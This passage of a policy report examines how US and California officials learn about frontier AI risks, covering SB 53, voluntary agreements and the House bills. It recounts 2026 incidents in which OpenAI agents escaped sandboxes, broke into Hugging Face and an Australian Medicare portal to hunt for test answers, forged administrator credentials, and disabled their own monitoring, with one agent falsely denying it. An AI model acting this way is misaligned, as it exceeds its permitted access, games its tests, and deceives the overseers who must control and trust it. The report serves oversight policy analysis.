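The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date.

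A company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could adopt six different sets.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

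### Where the audit results go

The Accord sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no audit result has to reach the government. The fullest account of the Accord's wording, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes no promise to give the reports to a federal agency or publish them, and the December deadlines did not add one. The Accord's stated aim is to give the company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

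A board committee could still help. Directors can overrule managers, and a written warning from an auditor is harder to ignore than a complaint from an engineer. But directors also owe duties to shareholders, and they may be reluctant to delay a product that competitors are about to match.

It is also unclear how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is real. The audit rules in Illinois's SB 315 address most of it and also require a redacted report to the state.

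State law could make part of the Accord enforceable. If a company names its Accord audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and later cancels the audit, California's attorney general could sue. Without SB 53, the promise would be enforceable only indirectly, for example if the company misled customers or investors about it.

The administration may learn more by asking developers. Its task force adopted a charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force also plans to talk to developers as it works, but developers can choose how much to tell it.

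### Training and internal use

None of these arrangements requires a company to tell the government that it is training a model, as Executive Order 14110 once did, or that its staff have started using one. The table compares the arrangements on the five questions that determine how much the government can see.

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | The Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | The NSA and other federal agencies | The company's board committee |
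| Compulsory? | No | No | No |
| Stage | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; a developer may ask about a model earlier | Training and deployment |
| Who checks | Government testers | Government testers, for cyber capabilities | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who else may see | No commitment to publish | Developers, "as appropriate" | Nobody outside the company by right |

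The Accord covers more of the development process than the other agreements because its controls apply during training, but it gives the government no information. CAISI and the NSA can see an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to show it to them. Testing shows what a model can do at the time of the test, but not how many copies the company is running, whether those copies are writing the code for the next model, or what permissions they have on the company's network.

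That is a serious gap, because a company could use a model for its own AI research for months before federal officials heard of it. SB 53's internal-use summaries may lack detail, but companies must send them to an official on a schedule that does not depend on a release.

CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, so it probably knows about some that companies are using internally. It may know much more from informal conversations, but outsiders can't tell. An official who learned something that way would have no right to have follow-up questions answered.

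### The case for national-security agencies

There is a good argument for leaving frontier risks to federal security agencies. The worst risks involve biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and the people who know most about them often have security clearances. The NSA knows which kinds of software flaws foreign governments exploit, while a state emergency office does not and would need help to judge a claim that a model is close to building a dangerous weapon. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous to share with 50 state governments.

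Voluntary arrangements can also be fast. CAISI signed up three more companies without new legislation, and the agencies finished the early-access framework in about two months. The Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule, by contrast, was still a proposal after four months.

Voluntary agreements also encourage candor. A company that fears a fine will have lawyers review every sentence it sends, and it may send as little as the law allows. It may be more open with testers who can't punish it and might help it find a flaw. Developers seem unlikely to hand over models without safeguards to an agency they expect to sue them. This is probably the strongest argument for CAISI's approach, and a law that made the center an enforcer might lead developers to trust it less.

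But none of this requires displacing state law. A developer can give a model to CAISI and also send a summary to Cal OES, and the largest developers have dealt with both since January. If a report to a state contained classified material, Congress could exempt that material and keep the rest of the reporting requirement. SB 53 already lets companies withhold sensitive details from what they publish.

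Security agencies are also poorly placed to monitor some AI risks. An AI agent that escapes a test and damages a stranger's server is closer to an industrial accident than an act of war, and a company that ignores its own safety rules is mainly a problem for a regulator. Part of the NSA's job is to break into foreign computer systems, so it has its own reasons to want powerful hacking models. Intelligence agencies also tend to share little information. Tech Policy Press interpreted the events of May as signs of an emerging system in which the intelligence community leads evaluation and the civilian regulator is "sidelined". Under such a system, the state officials who would have to respond to a disaster might not hear about a known danger. The June order offers state and local authorities help with AI tools for cyber defense, but it doesn't offer them findings about the models.

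### How much depends on goodwill

The main weakness of all these arrangements is that a company faces no legal penalty for staying silent. It has no duty to report an accident to CAISI, the NSA or the task force, and it pays no fine if it misses a deadline under the Accord. The June order includes a standard clause that stops anyone from suing to enforce it. A company has the strongest reason to keep quiet when it has something embarrassing to report, which is also when its disclosure would be most useful.

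Companies may have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. On April 30 the administration blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Competitors that saw this may cooperate even if no statute requires it. Conner calls the early-access program a "de facto" licensing system.

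This kind of pressure can get information out of companies, but it works best on those that need something from the White House, and it does nothing when the president isn't interested. It also gives developers no clear rule to follow, so officials could demand a great deal from one company and nothing from its rival. A reporting statute is slower and clumsier, but it imposes the same requirements on every company it covers.

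These voluntary arrangements could change quickly. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements after the presidency changed hands, and Trump dropped one version of the early-access order after a morning of phone calls. He or a successor could revoke the current order just as easily. Bills in Congress would write CAISI into law, which would help protect the center. But even a permanent center would need either developers' cooperation or the power to demand a model for testing.

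Federal officials would also lose the incident and whistleblower reports that California can now pass on to them. If Congress preempted all of SB 53, a safety employee who warned CAISI about a dangerous model would have less protection.

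## Who was told when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own by running programs, browsing websites and using other tools. In June, one agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. In July, a large group of them got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. By then, California's SB 53 had been in force for about half a year, and OpenAI had had a testing agreement with CAISI for almost two years.

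Officials did not learn of either breach through a reporting law. Law enforcement agencies first heard about the July attack from Hugging Face, the victim. Australia's government learned of its own breach from an email OpenAI sent 83 days later.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the July attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, but the agents found a way online. They shared what they had learned with each other and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this.

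The dates below come from that account, from a shorter disclosure that OpenAI (2026) published in July, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent had gone online without permission and was using an improvised message board | Its own observation |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team | An internal system had failed and had security holes | Internal incident response |
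| By July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken into its servers | Its own monitoring |
| By July 16 | Law enforcement and the public | The same, but not whose model it was | Hugging Face's report and blog post |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | An internal alert, then an investigation |
| By July 21 | Hugging Face and the public | The same | Notice from OpenAI, then a blog post |
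| July 28 | The public | The models had also used accounts on four other services | An update to the blog post |
| August 26 | The public | How the incident unfolded in detail | Reports by OpenAI and two outside research groups |

The first warning signs came about eight weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A duty to report incidents would not have solved this problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

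Hugging Face noticed the attack first but could not tell whose model was responsible. So for several days, law enforcement may have known that an AI system had broken into a company without knowing which developer to contact.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This doesn't establish which authorities OpenAI contacted, when, or how much it told them. CAISI may have been one of them, but nothing required OpenAI to tell it.

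OpenAI let outsiders check its account. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate the findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. This was more checking than SB 53 requires for any incident report, but OpenAI decided whom to invite and could have invited nobody.

### The Medicare portal breach

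The Australian case is easier to follow from the government's side because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct a timeline.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

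OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. They informed the national cyber security center the same day, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

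Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the delay and the Australian government for the other 14.

Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay and for writing to a general mailbox. The second complaint seems a little unfair, because Services Australia set up that address to receive cybersecurity tips from the public. But OpenAI's own agent had exploited the flaw, and staff sorting the inbox may have mistaken an email about a "security vulnerability" for a routine tip from an outside researcher.

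The Medicare breach also shows the limits of OpenAI's public updates on Hugging Face. On July 28, OpenAI reported finding no other activity as severe and only "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. The Medicare breach had happened more than five weeks earlier. OpenAI had probably not found it yet, so the update may have been honest, but an official who relied on it would have underestimated how far the problem had spread.

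Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect in the Carnegie report on SB 53 that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. SB 53 would not have given Australia such a report, because it does not expressly let Cal OES share reports with foreign governments.

### Applying SB 53's definition

California concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly does not fit three of them.

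- **Access to model weights.** This counts only if it leads to death or injury. The agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI has not reported that they took any weights, and there are no reports of injuries.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but no reported harm came close to the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
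- **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models, but this too counts only if it causes death or injury.

It is harder to say whether the last kind of incident applies, because it doesn't require injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

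The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls. It is less clear that they deceived the company, since they mostly exploited software flaws. But they also forged administrator credentials, which looks more like deception.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations seems narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it applies only to the deception clause, and only if the test was designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on particular pieces of software, and its own network was not supposed to be a target. The company could reply that any hacking test encourages a model to get around controls, and a court might agree.

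The remaining question is catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot", but it could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test did not make mass deaths or a billion-dollar disaster materially more likely. The state's conclusion is defensible, though a regulator who wanted a report could reasonably have argued for one.

The deception clause may fit a later case better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that one agent then falsely denied doing so. These agents seem to have been doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for tests would not help OpenAI,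 though it could still argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Any report it made to Cal OES is confidential.

The Medicare breach falls below the threshold too. The agent took data without authorization, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws would not have required a report of either breach even if they had been in force.

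### What a wider definition would have changed

The legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) call incident reporting essential to keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The Hugging Face breach was a clear example of an emerging risk, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it to anyone.

If the law had covered both breaches, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report each one. It linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so that report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. The Medicare report would have been due on August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. That report would have gone to California, which would then have had to find a way to alert the Australian government.

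A wider definition might have mattered more in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent go online without permission. If that counted as a loss of control, and if the company "discovers" an incident when any of its teams does, Cal OES would have received a report by mid-June, before either breach. Both conditions are doubtful, and OpenAI could have argued that nobody yet understood what the agent was doing.

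SB 53's other requirements would have revealed little about the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so it did not have to publish a transparency report about it, and its confidential internal-use summary did not have to name the model.

### What the subpoenas revealed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating after the Hugging Face attack, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The investigation became public in early September. Bonta told POLITICO that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He had an advantage that he may not have with other developers, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025.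 The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

On November 16 the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. The two figures may cover different kinds of events, and many of the 80 could be trivial. But the gap suggests that a compulsory investigation uncovered incidents OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

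In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of resisting the investigation by refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He says it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. As a result, the state says it still does not know the true extent of the violations, four months after the breach became public.

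OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep doing so. It also objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

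That last objection has some merit. According to Boone's account of the complaint, the state cites OpenAI's own publications against the company, including the October disclosure about monitoring and a research report on how hard it is to supervise capable models. A company that had published nothing would have given the state less to cite. Other developers may decide it's safer to say less, which is a drawback of relying on lawsuits when disclosure is voluntary.

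The state has to prove the allegations in its complaint. The most serious is that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. In its August report, OpenAI supports part of this allegation by acknowledging the warning signs and the missing safeguards, but it says the people handling the July 5 incident did not understand what the signs meant.

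The FTC is conducting its own inquiry into the 2026 agent incidents and can compel documents, written answers and testimony. It generally keeps what it collects confidential, so federal officials could learn a good deal that states and the public never see. An inquiry can also end without a case or a public explanation.

### Consumer law after preemption

The California suit relies on two general laws rather than on SB 53's reporting rules. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. A clause preempting state AI laws might leave both in place because neither was written for AI. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 made some allowance for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

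Two Supreme Court cases show why the wording would matter. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine accused a tobacco company of misleading them about "light" cigarettes. Federal law barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The Court let the smokers sue under Maine's general law on deceptive practices because the duty not to deceive was not based on smoking and health.

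In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), by contrast, members of a frequent-flyer program sued an airline under Illinois's general consumer fraud law. The Court held that federal law preempted that claim because it "related to" the airline's rates and services. It allowed their breach-of-contract claims because the airline itself had made the promises in the contract.

A clause preempting state laws "related to" AI development could therefore block much of California's suit, while one limited to laws that specifically regulate AI models probably would not. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards has the best chance of surviving, because every business has a duty not to deceive its customers. The nuisance claim is more likely to be blocked, because California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and OpenAI could argue that such an order regulates how it tests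 its models. The Supreme Court has read the word "requirement" in some federal statutes to include duties that courts impose in lawsuits as well as those that legislatures write.

A company could use the same arguments to fight a state subpoena, and might delay the investigation for months even if it lost. The FTC would not face these arguments, because federal preemption displaces only state law. But the FTC proposed in July to treat part of Colorado's AI law as preempted, so it is not an obvious replacement for state attorneys general.

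Preemption could also weaken consumer law indirectly. A deception case needs a statement by the company, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries. If Congress preempted that requirement, developers could publish vaguer promises or none, and attorneys general would have fewer specific claims to check against the facts.

### What an investigation misses

An investigation starts only when an official has a reason to suspect something. Bonta had one because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. If the agents had entered a company with weaker security, the breach might have stayed hidden until OpenAI reviewed its records, as the Medicare breach did. OpenAI could then have told the victim privately.

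KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other companies may have had none, not looked for them, or kept quiet about them. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. A subpoena to OpenAI doesn't provide that information about its competitors.

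Consumer-law cases are also slow. The California complaint came 17 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the parties may argue for years over what documents the company must produce. Such a case can still compensate victims or punish a company, but it does little for an emergency office that needs to know this week whether escaped agents are still running on other companies' servers. And consumer law gives officials no regular information about models that a company is training or using internally.

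The penalties may not be large enough to change that. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents at one violation each would come to $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation, and the state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices. But a company deciding whether to disclose an incident cannot predict how a judge will count violations.

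### Proposals to strengthen California's law

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law. In August, it called on California to expand SB 53's safeguards, Chen reported. The request is notable because the state soon sued the company, but a wider duty also suited OpenAI. It had already disclosed its worst known incident, and less forthcoming competitors would have had to disclose theirs too.

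Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but that his work was not finished. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill.

Newsom issued an executive order on September 18. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state AI safety laws. It had to consider four in particular:

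- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having independent verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

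The last item would close the gap that let the Hugging Face breach go unreported. The first two address the problem Bonta describes in his complaint, since an on-site verifier would not have to rely on blog posts and redacted messages. The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two new laws, one on certifying independent verification organizations and one on registering AI auditors, but it did not change what developers must report.

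California released its recommendations on November 18. They call for state-set baseline safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

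It is hard to decide how broad the new reporting duty should be. If every loss of control counted, OpenAI alone might have filed more than 80 reports, and Cal OES would have had to work out which ones mattered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this triage among the early design choices that will shape California's system for years. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets into someone else's computer system without permission. That would have covered both breaches without covering every failed attempt to cheat on a test. It would not cover agents that disable their developer's own monitoring, so the state would need a separate rule for those.

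A rule that applies only to escapes from tests would be a mistake because it could miss cases like the Medicare agent's. That agent broke into the portal while doing what Coker describes as internet-based research for OpenAI's staff, so it seems to have had permission to be online.

A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched through old records. Under SB 53, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if a company doesn't search and therefore discovers nothing. California could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep records, and having the independent verifiers check that they do.

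### Reporting on AI that builds its successors

The November recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. They call for "transparency into automated AI R&D" and for power to cap the practice. This would give California new information, because companies do not have to disclose in their SB 53 internal-use summaries how much of their research their models are doing.

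Incident reports can't fill that gap. A company could hand most of its research over to AI without an accident, and officials might then find that nobody at the company could fully explain how the next model worked. A useful report would have to come regularly and cover things outsiders can check, such as how much computing power the company uses for automated research.

Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker proposed a bill, introduced in December, that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving labs may devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The labs would send monthly safety reports for independent verification, and Cal OES would adjust the limits every quarter. To set the limits sensibly, Cal OES would need to know how each lab divides its computing power. No American authority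 now has a dedicated right to that information.

None of these proposals is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would let states require more than Congress does, but a federal law that barred additional state requirements would stop California from enforcing the wider reporting duties, even if the legislature had already passed them.

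## The 2026 bills in Congress that would replace state reporting

In March 2026 the White House published the recommendations for Congress that Trump had ordered the previous December. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. It is debatable whether SB 53 does. A quarterly summary for Cal OES costs a large developer very little, but the leaked draft of Trump's December order criticized SB 53 by name.

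Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Even so, two House texts that summer would have required frontier developers to report to the federal government, and a group of senators discussed going further.

### Preemption in exchange for online safety

The White House first looked for votes elsewhere. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had withdrawn her support for the 2025 moratorium over child safety and performers' rights, wrote a draft Senate bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, require disclosures about AI's effects on jobs, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

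By June the White House was negotiating a package with Blackburn and other senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) relays an Axios report on the terms. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in exchange, pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies) and a federal age-verification rule. Free speech groups objected.

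The trade would have addressed the concerns that defeated the moratorium, but none of the three online safety measures deals with frontier development. If the preemption had covered SB 53, officials would have lost that law's incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the online safety measures would not have replaced them.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. He calls the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", but also the best federal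 framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed.

The draft borrows heavily from SB 53. Large frontier developers, again defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, would publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers would publish a transparency report with each new model. The draft would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less even from reporting incidents, which SB 53 requires of any company that trains a large enough model. The government could therefore lose track of a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet.

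The biggest gain is in incident reporting. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft;
- "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures";
- loss of control of the model.

An incident would be reportable under the draft even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and very probably the Medicare one too. The draft leaves out SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer, but agents that switch off their developer's monitoring would probably count as a failure of risk mitigation. That phrase may be too broad, because it could cover every time a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Unless the Commerce Department narrowed it by rule, officials might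 have to search for the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

Developers would have 15 days to report to CAISI, as they now have with Cal OES, and 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' summary of the draft, says the 24-hour report would also go to CAISI, but ArentFox Schiff reads the draft as requiring developers to send it to a law enforcement agency. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a developer that reported two weeks late could owe $14 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

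State officials would keep some access to the reports. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive all the non-public information from the transparency and audit provisions, and could help enforce those provisions, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). All 50 states could therefore get reports that only three have laws requiring. But the reports would go to attorneys general, so an emergency office such as Cal OES would depend on its state's attorney general to pass on a warning.

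The draft would create a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with the state laws. This reporting looks much like the summaries required by SB 53, except that it would go to the federal government. Developers would also have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. The draft does not revive Executive Order 14110's requirement that companies report planned training runs.

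### Auditors and a larger CAISI

SB 53 lets developers assess themselves. Under the House draft, each large developer would hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, within a year of enactment. The auditor would report to CAISI every six months. It would check whether the company had obeyed the law, as an Illinois auditor will, and whether its precautions were good enough. Precautions would be judged by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment.

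CAISI could order an extra audit after an incident. Auditors could refer violations to federal and state prosecutors, and would have to do so if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under SB 53, by contrast, officials learn of a danger only if the developer, an employee, or a member of the public reports it.

Bullock thinks federal licensing would fix a weakness in Illinois's law. Developers there choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. The House draft would let Commerce set rules on auditors' independence and on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of what developers publish. Commerce could then require a better framework from xAI, which Bullock says complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a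 "barebones" one that the state can't make it improve.

CAISI would change from a voluntary testing center into something close to a regulator. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for it, up from a current budget of about $15 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Much would depend on whether the Commerce Department wanted to do the job. Bullock notes that Secretary Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

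He also finds two gaps. It isn't clear what happens to a company that hires an auditor, opens its files and then ignores the findings. And the whistleblower section protects employees and contractors only if they report a violation of federal law. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law, and officials are least likely to get those reports any other way. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix both gaps.

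### How far the three-year bar reaches

In return, the draft would for three years stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people deploy and use AI.

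Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a gentler word than "preempt", which it uses for a list of other state laws. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text makes no such distinction. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override California's or Illinois's laws, which seems to be a mistake, at least for frontier reporting. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum both expect the clause to preempt all three frontier laws.

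The definition of development fits some of SB 53's duties better than others. Deployment means making a model available to a third party, and a developer can use a model internally before doing that or without ever doing it. The bar therefore clearly covers the internal-use summaries. California might keep part of its incident reporting by arguing that incidents involving released models are a matter of deployment. It would still receive no reports of accidents during testing, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

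Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does and give little weight to its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states may not do. Under that approach, the draft would also displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and California's law on disclosing training data. It might displace some state laws on chatbots for children, if companies can comply only by changing how they train a model.

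The bar on state laws and the federal duties on transparency and audits would both end after three years. CAISI's new legal basis would also expire then, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, so the full system might run for only two years.

After that, unless Congress renewed it, federal officials would again depend on voluntary testing. State laws would presumably become enforceable again, since preemption does not repeal them, but state offices might have no staff left to read the reports. Trahan's office says the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged. But if a later Congress renewed the ban on state laws and let the reporting duties lapse, officials would know less than they do today.

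### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which might let CAISI remain a testing partner that developers do not have to fear.

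The table compares SB 53 with both House texts. The last column draws on the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026).

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
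| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer | Reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Not listed separately | As in SB 53 |
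| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments to Cal OES, normally every three months | Confidential reports of catastrophic risk | Reports of catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly compliance audit; ongoing review by a licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation | Employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law | No provision in the summary |
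| Expiry | None | Three years after enactment | None in the summary |

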